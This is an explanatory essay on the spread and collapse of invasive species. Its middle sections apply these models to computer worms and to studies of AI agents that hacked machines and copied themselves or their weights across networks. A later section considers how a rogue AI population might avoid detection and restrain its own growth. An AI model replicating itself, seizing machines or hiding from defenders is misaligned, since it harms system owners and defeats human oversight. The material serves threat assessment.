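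*Dispersal Data and the Spread of Invading Organisms* (Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche, 1996) replaced the bell curve with whatever distribution the data suggested. In its model, a population first multiplies by R₀, its growth per generation, and then scatters. If the chance of a journey falls at least exponentially with its length, the front settles to a constant speed. If the chance falls more slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail" and the front keeps accelerating. The crowded core of the range sends out more long-distance travellers every generation, so they land further and further ahead.

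Kot and colleagues fitted five curves to old data on marked fruit flies, which had been recaptured up to 380 metres from where they were released. The best-fitting curve had a fat tail. If the population grows tenfold each generation, their formula for this curve puts its edge about 3.6 km out after six generations and 15.6 km out after twelve. With the bell curve, which fitted worst, the edge is less than 1 km out after twelve.

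Nobody had recaptured a fly beyond 380 metres, so almost all of the enormous difference comes from extrapolation. Kot and colleagues warn about this, and they note that every organism has a maximum range and that cutting off the tail of the dispersal distribution there makes the speed constant again, though possibly very high. An invasion therefore can't realistically accelerate forever, but it could accelerate for its first few decades.

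Some organisms travel very long distances. Wheat stem rust, a fungus with wind-borne spores, moved north through North America at about 54 km a day in 1923. In 1925 it appeared almost simultaneously across 970 km, perhaps after a single shower of spores.

When people carry a species that barely moves by itself, the distribution of its dispersal distances can have a fat tail. Researchers often describe human travel with a power law, in which long trips are rare but not vanishingly so. According to *Spatial heterogeneities of human-mediated dispersal vectors accelerate the range expansion of invaders* (2020), an invasion with this kind of dispersal generally has no finite front speed, and the species ends up scattered across the whole area.

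### Colonies ahead of the front

The mathematical biologist Nanako Shigesada wanted to explain why many invasions speed up. In her 1995 model with two colleagues, which she recalls in *Mathematical Biology*, most individuals wander locally, but a small proportion occasionally make long journeys. These travellers start new colonies, which grow and eventually merge with the main range. Depending on how often new colonies form and how far away they are, the range expands steadily, switches from a slow pace to a faster one, or keeps accelerating.

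Many small colonies gain territory faster than one large range of the same total area because they have more edge. A single circular range of 10,000 km² has an edge about 354 km long, so if the edge advances by 1 km a year, the range gains about 354 km² in a year. A hundred separate circular colonies of 100 km² each have ten times as much edge in total, so they gain territory about ten times as fast even if their edges also advance by only 1 km a year.

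The spongy moth spreads this way in North America. According to *Stratified Dispersal*, campers and other vehicles can carry its egg masses a hundred miles, but the wind carries newly hatched caterpillars only to nearby trees. Traps in the Appalachians in 1995 showed isolated colonies well ahead of the solidly infested zone.

The two kinds of movement are easy to tell apart in the Argentine ant. Queens and workers start a new colony by walking to a nearby site. In 2001 Andrew Suarez and colleagues reconstructed the ant's spread from published reports, museum records and their own surveys. The maximum distance colonies advanced on foot averaged 150 metres a year. The ant's long jumps, mostly with human help, averaged about a thousand times as far. On foot, the ant would take a thousand years to advance 150 km, yet it established itself on six continents and many islands within about a century.

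Later measurements of local spread are lower still. *The Introduced Argentine Ant (Linepithema humile) on the California Channel Islands* (Boser, Merrill and colleagues, 2018) reports 10 to 57 metres a year on San Clemente Island. Such figures are useful for clearing ants from one valley, but they are almost no help in predicting which city the ants will reach next, since that depends on where people send plants, soil and freight.

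### How an Allee effect holds a front back

Long-distance travellers usually arrive alone or in small numbers. If the species has a strong Allee effect, most of them die out, and the front can advance only where enough individuals move past its edge together.

Kot and colleagues used a simplified model in which any place above a critical density fills up by the next generation and any place below it empties. At the edge of the occupied area, individuals arrive from one side only, so the density there is half the maximum. The front therefore advances if the critical density is less than half the maximum and retreats if it is more, even though the population behind it is thriving. With this kind of growth, the fat-tailed dispersal curve for fruit flies produces an invasion that spreads at a constant speed instead of accelerating.

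The population must also occupy a large enough area at the start. For one of the fruit fly curves, where the critical density is a fifth of the maximum, a population in a strip less than about 18 metres wide collapses because too many flies leave the strip. A population in a wider strip spreads slowly at first, and its front eventually moves about 33 metres per generation.

Because of this slow start, an Allee effect can also make an invasion accelerate for a while. Starlings and Japanese beetles both spread faster over time in eastern North America. Either fat tails or Allee effects could explain this, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve alone.

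### Computer worms

A worm can reach a computer on another continent about as easily as one in the next room. Suppose each infected machine tries s addresses a second, chosen at random from all T addresses on the internet, and that V machines are vulnerable. If I machines are already infected, the chance that an attempt finds a new victim is (V − I)/T, so:

dI/dt = s × I × (V − I)/T

This worm model is logistic growth, or the Fisher equation without its movement term, with r equal to sV/T and K equal to V. The number of infected machines grows exponentially while most targets are uninfected, then levels off as they run out. Every copy of a worm can reach uninfected targets until few remain, whereas most muskrats in a population spreading in a circle live behind the front among other muskrats, so the area they cover grows only with the square of time.

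The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 is the best-known measured case. A team led by David Moore estimated that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

The logistic equation fits the start of Slammer's spread well. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, that doubling time implies about 4,700 infection attempts per second from each machine, and Moore's team measured an average of about 4,000. The equation predicts that Slammer would reach 90% of its targets in under three minutes. The actual spread was slower because the worm's own traffic clogged parts of the network. Code Red, a slower worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes and followed the logistic curve more closely.

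The Morris worm, which a Cornell graduate student released on 2 November 1988, is harder to fit to a curve. Accounts usually say it infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there when people came up with the figure, says somebody guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. The worm also took many of its targets from address lists on infected machines, so it did not spread at random. It still reached computers across the United States overnight, and so many copies piled up on some of them that they became unusable.

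### The Toronto-led worm

The AI worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) spread over days rather than minutes. The team, led from the University of Toronto, set up a copy of a small company's network with 33 virtual machines. They started one agent, left it alone for a week, and repeated this 15 times. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and put a working copy of itself on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The chains of copies averaged about five generations, and the longest reached seven.

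About 44% of the worm's attempts to break into a machine succeeded, and 88% of the machines it broke into ended up running a copy. In Import AI, Clark multiplied the worm's success rates at each step to get his own estimate of about 37% for the whole cycle. A failed attempt mattered less than these rates suggest, because other copies kept trying the same machine.

The number of copies rose in a nearly straight line and then levelled off, without the exponential start that Slammer had. Growth did not speed up as copies accumulated, so each copy must have been adding fewer machines than the first ones did. Guan and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the small size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining machines. Twenty copies in a week works out to an average doubling time of about a day and a half.

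The test conditions favored the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The model often made mistakes when installing itself, so the team gave it ready-made tools for copying. In the main runs, the copies also ran the model on a shared pool of graphics chips outside the network, so the worm did not have to set up the model anywhere new. In separate tests, that step worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues accept that the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker starting with a single suitable machine, but they also deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

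The worm worked out a separate attack for each target, so its V in the logistic equation is larger than that of a worm like Slammer, which needed one particular flaw. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, but the worm, given the published descriptions, still took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. Fixing a single flaw would remove only some of its targets, though the same ability could help defenders find and repair weaknesses first. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, makes this point in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*.

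### Palisade's chain of copies

Palisade Research set a harder task, in which a model had to copy its own weights to each new machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as a success if the copy on the second machine answered questions. Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, which are open-weight, ran on a single data-centre graphics chip.

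| Model | What it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the widely quoted 81% is the rate at which Claude installed a different company's model. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, and counting those refusals as failures would cut its success rate from 19% to 7%. But anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Capability has risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs.

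Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies by starting new runs from saved, successful copies of the largest Qwen model. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed, so the copies had not necessarily become worse.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working. If each step had the 33% success rate from the main tests, three in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but it does not measure how often one would succeed.

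The targets were easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no further defences, and the login details the agent needed were stored where real websites rarely keep them. The agent also knew the name of its next target. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, poorly protected machines with suitable graphics chips would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

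That would mean a small V, and agents also make far fewer attempts than Slammer did. Even with 75,000 vulnerable machines, only about one internet address in 57,000 would belong to one. An agent that made ten careful attempts an hour at random addresses would need about eight months to find its first vulnerable machine. AI agents therefore could not spread by trying random addresses, as Slammer did. They would have to choose their targets, and how fast they spread would depend heavily on how well they chose.

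### Are AI models too big to spread?

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. The weights of the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests take up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much. Copying them takes about 16 minutes over a fast company connection of 1 gigabit a second, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. This is one reason Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, told Live Science that copying a full model is nothing like copying a small worm. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself, because it needs too much hardware.

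Smaller models take much less time to send. If compression brought a 27-billion-parameter model, the size of Palisade's best self-copier, down to about 20 gigabytes, the same home connection could send it in a little over two hours. Air and colleagues say models up to about 40 billion parameters can run on the best consumer graphics cards. But compression can make a model less capable, and Palisade did not test how much it would lower the success rate of self-copying.

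A large transfer might not stand out even on a monitored network, because companies that work with AI routinely move models. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

The Toronto-led design partly avoids the problem, because most infected machines don't need to run the model themselves. Only 5 of the 33 machines could have run it. Copies on the others sent their queries to a machine that could, so even a cheap household device could take part. But these copies can't plan anything if they lose contact with every machine running the model. Defenders could therefore disable many copies by shutting down the few machines that run it, as long as they found all of them before the worm set up replacements.

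Small models are also improving. The model in the Toronto-led worm dated from 2025, and about two-thirds of its failed break-ins failed because of faulty code rather than a bad plan. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B copied itself in none of 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31.

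## Populations that boom and then collapse

The equations for muskrats and computer worms both describe populations that level off when they run out of room. Some invaders instead multiply to enormous numbers and then collapse, occasionally to nothing. Nobody knows how often this happens, and many collapses come after the invader has done its damage. The evidence is poor that most invasions resolve themselves, although several popular books on invasive species draw that conclusion from these collapses.

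### What counts as a bust

*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) defines a solitary boom and bust as one in which a population rises rapidly from a low level to a high one, then drops and stays far below its peak, possibly at zero. In a recurrent boom and bust, the rise and fall repeat. Strayer and colleagues set no universal threshold for a boom or a bust, because a fall that matters in one lake may be trivial in another and a forest changes much more slowly than plankton. They want each study to choose its own threshold before looking at the data.

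Few studies of booms and busts have been this careful. Of the 56 papers Strayer and colleagues reviewed, 23 supported their claim of a boom and bust with a verbal description. Among the papers that gave the size of the decline, nine reported a drop of 50% to 74% and ten reported a drop of more than 98%. About 40% of the studies lasted ten years or less.

The usual measure of a collapse, the fall from the highest count to the lowest one after it, also exaggerates the decline. Suppose a population holds steady at 1,000, but yearly counts vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 300. Over 30 years, the highest count will typically be about 1,600 and the lowest about 400. If the low year follows the high one, the measure gives a 75% collapse even though the population never changed. When Strayer and colleagues tried this measure on simulated populations, they often found busts where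 there were none.

Comparing averages is safer. One measure they suggest is:

B = (early mean − late mean) / early mean

If a population averages 1,000 in the years after its initial growth and 400 in the last years of the record, B is 0.6. Randomly shuffling the years many times shows how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large. Another method is to search for years in which the average shifts abruptly. In the simulations, this method raised few false alarms but typically dated the bust four or five years late. Proving a bust therefore requires many years of counts, including several after the fall.

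### How common collapses are

Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, looked for established invaders that had lost at least 90% of their numbers in under 30 years. They concluded that spontaneous crashes were a minor phenomenon, and that competitors introduced later had probably caused several of the apparently spontaneous ones. But Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) found that falls of 90% within ten years were frequent among introduced birds.

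The Argentine ant in New Zealand is one of the best-known cases. Meghan Cooling and colleagues revisited 150 places where people had recorded the ant. They reported in late 2011 that it had vanished from 40% of those places, after about 14 years on average. Many of the surviving populations had shrunk from nests spread over several hectares to one or two nests. Other ants had recovered where the Argentine ant had vanished.

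The ant specialist Darren Ward immediately disputed this finding. In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), he argues that the colonies had probably just moved, since Argentine ants often shift their nests when local conditions change. The recovery of the other ants is consistent with both explanations, because they would return whether the invaders had died or left. The survey is good evidence that Argentine ants abandon places they once dominated, but weaker evidence that they are declining across the country.

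*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) describes population collapses in two invasive species. Lionfish, venomous predators from the Indo-Pacific, increased by about 70% a year on 64 reefs in the Bahamas where nobody fished for them or removed them, then levelled off for two to seven years or more. On some reefs their numbers later fell by as much as 99% within four years, for no known reason. Signal crayfish, an American species, collapsed in 41% of the 44 Swedish lakes that one study followed, after 10.8 years on average, and did not recover. Emigration is a much less likely explanation for the crayfish than for the lionfish, because crayfish can't easily walk to another lake.

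Native species can also boom and bust. In *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, Oro and Tirabassi (2026) followed 47 waterbird species for 40 years as they returned to 53 restored Spanish wetlands. They found a boom and bust in more than 75% of the cases they could classify, partly because their broad definition requires only a peak with lower periods on either side. Even so, the result makes it harder to read a bust as the natural end of an invasion, since these birds were native to the region.

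European rivers have some of the longest records of introduced invertebrates, but the data for any one place can be sparse. *Understanding the complex dynamics of zebra mussel invasions* uses 178 time series from nine countries with 1,451 records of the mussel, or about eight per series, which makes it hard to tell a lasting collapse from a run of bad years.

### Why populations collapse

Strayer and colleagues found that only 16 of the 56 papers had demonstrated a cause, while 35 had merely proposed one.

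An invader can use up its food or spoil its habitat. Earthworms invading forests in north-eastern North America may boom on leaf litter that built up before they arrived, then decline once they have eaten it. Smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary grew vigorously for about five years, then declined because it had trapped so much sediment that the tide no longer covered it for long enough.

New enemies and competitors can also bring a population down. The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis*, which reached the Black Sea in ships' ballast water, had already fallen to about a fifth of its 1989 peak when another comb jelly that feeds almost entirely on it arrived in 1997. *Mnemiopsis* numbers soon fell sharply again. But a population does not always collapse as its enemies accumulate. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to over 99% in 20 years, partly because native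 crabs learned to eat them. There were still as many mussels as before, because enough young ones settled each year to replace those that died.

Native prey can evolve better defences, with the same uncertain effect on the invader's numbers.

Phil Lester, who led the research on the New Zealand ants, suspected that they collapsed because low genetic diversity had left them with little resistance to disease, according to Zee News' *New Zealand's invasive ants vanishing*. This was a guess, and several invaders with hardly any genetic variation have thrived for a long time.

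Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the invader. Many foreign plants flourish on disturbed ground, disappear as taller vegetation grows back, and boom again after the next disturbance.

Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg think that two of these causes often act in sequence. An invader eats its best prey until none is left, then survives on poorer kinds, which weakens it. Years later a disease or a competitor destroys the weakened population and is taken to be the only cause. The lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico may be an example, because their numbers fell by more than three-quarters around the time of an outbreak of skin ulcers but kept falling after the outbreak had peaked. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg chose their four examples to illustrate the theory, and they say that only a systematic review could show how common the pattern is.

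### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew, a remote island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea, as a food reserve for the staff of a navigation station. The station soon closed and the people left. The biologist David Klein counted about 1,350 reindeer in 1957, 6,000 in 1963 and 42 in 1966. *Note to File* (Lee, 2023) reprints Klein's 1968 account.

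The average growth rate up to the peak was:

r = ln(6,000/29) / 19 ≈ 0.28 per year

The reindeer herd grew by about 32% a year, equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of 28%, and doubled roughly every two and a half years.

A population can overshoot if it grows very fast and responds late to crowding. Take a simple model in which each year's growth depends on the numbers at the start of that year:

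next year's N = N + gN × (1 − N/K)

K is the population the habitat can support, here 1,000, and g is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. With g at 2.5, a population of 800 rises to 1,200, then alternates between 600 and 1,200. With g at 0.32, close to the reindeer's rate, it rises from 800 to about 850 and gradually levels off at 1,000. So the reindeer were breeding too slowly for this kind of delay to explain their collapse.

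On St Matthew, however, K did not stay fixed. Reindeer depend on lichen in winter, and lichen grows extremely slowly. The island had a thick mat of it that no reindeer had ever grazed, so the herd was eating accumulated lichen rather than new growth. Because the population grew at 28% a year, half of all the grazing since 1944 took place in the last two and a half years before the peak. If regrowth was negligible, half the original lichen was still there two and a half years before it ran out.

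Klein cites an older estimate that a range can safely carry at most 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, or 2,000 to 2,300 for the whole island. At the growth rate between his first two counts, the herd would have passed that level around 1959. Four years later it was nearly three times as large. The island had no wolves to slow the herd's growth, and the reindeer had nowhere to migrate to. By then the lichen on the old winter pastures was seldom more than a centimetre deep, compared with 8 to 12 centimetres on a neighbouring island without reindeer.

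In the winter of 1963–64, the nearest weather stations measured record snow, and almost the whole herd starved. The bones Klein examined had no fat left in the marrow. He found 42 survivors in 1966, with no calves among them and only one male, which had undersized antlers. The last female died in 1981, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer*.

Klein blamed a combination of overgrazed lichen, the size of the herd, the animals' poor condition and the snow. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), blame the snow alone. Klein had reported that calves per 100 cows fell from 75 to 60 between 1957 and 1963, but the paper shows that the 75 came from an unrepresentative sample and that the true figure was about 60 in both years. The reindeer had lost around 40% of their weight, but that only brought them down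 to the size of mainland reindeer. Caribou in Arctic Canada have also suffered winter crashes at very low densities. On Bathurst Island, 83% of the caribou died in 1996–97, when there was only about one per 33 square kilometres.

Miller and colleagues are right that the herd was still growing fast, but Klein noted that reindeer on St Paul Island survived the same winter well, and that many died on Nunivak Island without a mass die-off. Nobody recorded the weather on St Matthew, so the snow there may have been worse. The snow probably determined when the herd crashed, and the missing lichen probably made the crash more severe, but the counts cannot show by how much. Miller and colleagues accept that food would eventually have limited the herd. On their reading there was even less warning, because the reindeer were breeding normally until the last summer.

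### Why waiting for a bust is a poor policy

Simberloff and Gibbons reject saving money by waiting for an invader to collapse by itself, except for the few species that have collapsed repeatedly, because an invader may do lasting damage before it crashes. The lichen on St Matthew Island had regained only about 10% of its original mass more than 20 years after the reindeer starved. A collapse of the brown tree snake would likewise come too late for most of Guam's forest birds.

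Invasions can also do little harm at first. *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities* (Soto, 2024) used decades of records from European fresh waters and found that native invertebrates often showed little harm in the first five years after a foreign species appeared, but that later effects were mostly negative. Judging an invasion's severity after five years would therefore often have given the wrong answer.

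Native species also don't necessarily regain their place after a bust. In much of the Great Lakes, the quagga mussel, a closely related invader, replaced the zebra mussel, and the two species together became far more numerous than zebra mussels had been alone. Many of the other recorded busts happened because people trapped, poisoned or harvested the invader, so they are not evidence for leaving invaders alone.

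### What could make a rogue AI population collapse

Running out of stolen computing power would probably not cause a collapse by itself. Reindeer use up the lichen they eat, but running an agent does not use up a computer. A shortage of computers should therefore make a population level off, as the Toronto-led worm did on its network of 33 machines. The exception is overloading, which disabled some of the computers the Morris worm infected and the server that OpenAI's agents relied on.

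Security flaws can be used up, as lichen can by grazing. Attackers draw attention to a flaw by using it, and it is gone once owners install a fix. Suppose a population of 10,000 agents loses 10% of its members a week and adds 30% through a single flaw. If everyone fixed the flaw on the same day, the additions would stop, but the population would still take more than six weeks to halve, and about 40 agents would remain after a year. In practice, many owners never install fixes, which is one reason some worms persist for years. The remaining agents could multiply again when the next flaw appeared, causing repeated booms and busts. They would die out only if the population needed a minimum size to recover and had fallen below it.

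A weakness shared by identical copies could cause a much faster collapse. If defenders found a message that made one agent stop working, it might stop every agent running the same model, much as one disease might have swept through genetically similar ants. Differences in instructions and memory would protect some agents, and using several models would make the population safer still. Agents running different models can still share a weakness if they all depend on one stolen cloud account or one supplier of computing power.

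A sudden drop in activity would be hard to interpret. Even investigators with access to OpenAI's records could not explain why so many of its agents stopped at once on 12 July. Defenders watching a rogue population from outside would know much less. The agents might have moved, as Ward thinks the ants did.

### Would agents that plan ahead avoid overshooting?

Unlike the reindeer, which could not measure how much lichen remained, AI agents could estimate how many vulnerable machines were left and how quickly defenders were fixing them, and slow down before they ran out. But they would also have to restrain one another. If ten independent groups rely on the same flaw and nine use it sparingly, the tenth can still exploit it so heavily that defenders fix it everywhere, and all ten lose it. Each group therefore has a reason to exploit the flaw heavily before another group does. Even OpenAI's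 agents, which had agreed on signals for holding back, sometimes ignored one another's requests to pause.

Restraint can also evolve without foresight. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg simulated a habitat patch that new predators and prey keep entering from many similar patches. Predators that hunt too efficiently wipe out their best prey and soon disappear from the patch, so they send out fewer colonists in the long run than moderate predators, which gradually take over. Moderate predators win because the greedy ones mostly ruin their own patch. On the internet, a fix prompted by one greedy group of AIs can reach machines everywhere, so restrained groups would suffer too.

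A single population under common direction would have a better chance of limiting its own growth, and it would have another reason to do so, since rapid growth attracts attention. Such a population might never visibly boom, and so might never collapse. Waiting for a collapse would then be least effective against agents that plan well.

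## How much harm invaders do, and the dispute about it

Few invaders do as much damage as Guam's brown tree snake. More than 37,000 introduced species have established themselves somewhere in the world, and researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of them. Yet introduced species have contributed to a large share of recorded extinctions since 1500, mostly on islands and often by eating native animals. Introduced plants have spread widely but have so far wiped out few native plants. Ecologists disagree about what to conclude from this, partly because they disagree about what counts as harm.

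### Extinctions that involve introduced species

Most global figures come from the Red List, a database where the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) records how close species are to extinction and what threatens them. In 2016 Céline Bellard, Phillip Cassey and Tim Blackburn used it to rank the causes of extinction among plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. According to *Alien plants and animals drive native species to extinction* (2016), a summary from the University of Adelaide, introduced species ranked second on average, just behind hunting, harvesting and other overuse. They ranked first for amphibians, reptiles and mammals.

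Introduced species ranked first among causes of extinction overall once researchers used newer data and included more kinds of animal. In *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020), Petr Pyšek and colleagues report that these species contributed to 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, or 300 of 935 (32%) in total. Introduced species were the only listed cause of 126 of those extinctions.

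However, the Red List gave no cause for 461 of those 935 species. Leaving these out raises the share involving introduced species from 32% to 63%. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, reports that invaders contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions but were the only cause of 16%. Leaving out species with no listed cause probably explains the 60% figure, which IUCN says also comes from Red List data.

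Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, used a stricter test. They attributed an extinction to invaders alone only where the species' Red List entry listed this as confirmed or highly likely, and found 84 such species out of 981, or 9%. They attributed the 66% of extinctions not linked to invaders to other factors, which is too strong, because many of those extinctions probably have no known cause. If about half of the 981 extinctions have no known cause, as in 2017, invaders alone account for about 17% of those with a known cause, close to the IPBES figure.

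| Extinctions counted | Introduced species involved | Introduced species the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Red List 2017, all 935 | 32% | 13% |
| Red List 2017, the 474 with a listed cause | 63% | 27% |
| Roy and colleagues | 60% | 16% |
| Peh and Bird, all 981 | 22% confirmed, up to 34% | 9% |

An invader that is "involved" in an extinction may have done nearly all the damage or very little of it. Peh and Bird report that about 300 species of small fish called cichlids disappeared from Lake Victoria in East Africa after people introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish. Overfishing and nutrient pollution made the loss worse, so the perch was not the only cause. It would therefore be wrong to say that invaders "caused" 60% of extinctions. But the 9% figure doesn't show that they hardly matter, because many of the species that had other problems might have survived without the invader.

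### Predators and competitors

The best extinction records are for birds. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, counted 279 species and subspecies lost since 1500 and found that invaders had contributed to 152 of the losses. They linked 117 of these to predation, 31 to habitat damage, 29 to disease and only 6 to competition, counting some losses under more than one cause.

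Competition from invaders is common, but it seldom drives a native species extinct. Roy and colleagues found competition in 24% of cases where invaders harmed native species, and predation in 18%. Competitors therefore look slightly worse than predators across all kinds of harm, but predators look about twenty times worse if only bird extinctions are counted.

Introduced mammals are among the most destructive predators. In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues linked them, above all cats and rats, to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of modern extinctions in those three groups. They also found that 30 predator species had harmed a further 596 threatened vertebrate species, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of species extinctions*. The danger varies between islands. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, a statistical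 model of losses from islands, predicts that removing the mammals could halve the risk to highly threatened birds and mammals on small, dry islands but may achieve little on large, wet ones.

The rosy wolfsnail, a predator from the Americas, did some of the fastest damage. People released it on Pacific islands to control the giant African land snail, which later invaded Christmas Island's forests. The wolfsnail attacked native tree snails instead, and 51 species of one family disappeared in less than ten years. Largely because of the wolfsnail, half of the species that Peh and Bird count as destroyed by invaders alone are molluscs.

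Introduced plants have a very different record. Mark Davis, who helped develop the theory of unused resources, argued in 2003 that competition from introduced species rarely drives native ones extinct. Foreign species that have gone wild make up nearly a fifth of North America's plants, but there is little or no evidence that they have eliminated a native plant. In 2008 Dov Sax and Steven Gaines made a similar point about islands. By their figures, 2,069 foreign plants have gone wild in New Zealand, more than the number of native species, but only three native plants are known to have died out (New York Times, 2008).

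In *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016), Paul Downey and David Richardson looked for counterexamples. They found no conclusive case of a native plant driven extinct by introduced plants alone, and only five extinctions for which the Red List named introduced plants as one cause. Introduced species of all kinds contributed to 39 plant extinctions, so animals such as goats and cattle were probably responsible for most of them. Introduced species seem to endanger plants, too, more by eating them than by crowding them out.

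### Why competition takes longer

Competitors and predators affect different parts of a population's growth. Suppose a population of N₀ individuals has a yearly birth rate b and death rate m for each individual, counting only young that survive to adulthood as births. If m is larger than b, the time until roughly one individual is left is:

t = ln(N₀) / (m − b)

Competition for light or food often hurts the young most, so it mainly reduces b. At worst, b falls to zero and the population shrinks only as fast as its adults would die anyway. If no more seedlings survived in a population of 10,000 trees that live 200 years on average (m = 0.005), the last tree would die after about 1,840 years. For 10,000 birds that live five years on average, the same calculation gives 46 years.

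Predators raise the death rate, m, which has no such limit. If rats raised those birds' death rate from 0.2 to 1.2 a year and the birth rate stayed at 0.2, they would die out in about nine years.

Competition also often stops short of extinction. In the standard equations for two competing species, a native species that coexists with an invader settles at:

N = K − αI

A competing invader reduces the natives to K − αI, where K is the number of natives the place could support without the invader, I is the number of invaders, and α is the effect of one invader compared with that of one more native. If K is 1,000, I is 800 and α is 0.9, the natives fall to 280 and stay there. They die out only if αI exceeds K everywhere they live. A native plant that loses to an invader on good soil can often survive where the soil is too poor for the invader. Predators can wipe out natives more easily because,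 as Sax told The New York Times, an animal that can eat a species can eat it wherever it lives. If the predator has other food, as Guam's snakes did, its numbers also stay high when the native prey becomes rare.

Disease spread by an invader can reduce a native population as fast as predation can. North American grey squirrels compete with Britain's native red squirrels and can carry a virus that kills the reds. In 2006 Steven Rushton and colleagues estimated that red squirrels declined 17 to 25 times faster where the greys carried the virus than where they did not.

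### Are plant extinctions only delayed?

If a tree species can take more than a thousand years to disappear, New Zealand's three known plant extinctions are weak evidence that its native plants are safe. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for extinctions that past changes have made unavoidable but that have not happened yet. It resembles invasion debt, except that the delayed effect is the loss of native species rather than the spread of foreign ones. Sax and Gaines themselves raised the possibility of an extinction debt.

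Peh and Bird cite several studies that found early signs of such a debt. Foreign acacias and a foreign grass reduced the stock of native seeds in the soil, and an invasive honeysuckle reduced seed production by native woodland herbs. Long-lived plants and buried seeds can hide these declines for decades.

The best evidence comes from California, where European grasses have pushed native wildflowers into patches of poor soil. Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine measured the patches and modelled how often wildflowers would die out in each one and return from other patches. They reported in 2013 that the grasses had made the patches smaller and made it harder for seeds to travel between them. They predicted that some species would eventually vanish from the whole landscape, but that this could take hundreds of years.

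The delay is real, but its length is unknown. Peh and Bird say that the risk to plants is greatly underestimated, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that nobody can estimate the time lags. A debt also gives people time to act, by clearing the invader or storing seeds, but they had less than ten years to save the snails that the wolfsnail ate.

### Cause and correlation

Gurevitch and Padilla's main complaint in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (2004) is that ecologists had often mistaken correlation for cause. Invaders tend to arrive along with roads, farms and fishing fleets. If native plants decline while foreign ones increase, the foreign plants may be the cause, or ploughing may have harmed the native plants and helped the foreign ones. They also found that introduced species were listed as a cause for less than 2% of the extinct species on the Red List.

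Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou challenged that number the next year. They could find causes for only 170 of the 680 extinct animals then on the list, but introduced species had played a part in 91 of those 170 (54%). Peh and Bird describe this as a rise from 2% to 25%, but the 25% appears to be the share of extinct animals with a known cause.

The challenge corrected the count but did not fully answer the complaint, because a listed cause is often an expert's judgement. For birds that disappeared long ago, Szabo and colleagues sometimes had to infer the cause from what was harming other species in the same place. If experts already believe that rats destroy island birds, they will tend to blame rats for a disappearance that nobody saw.

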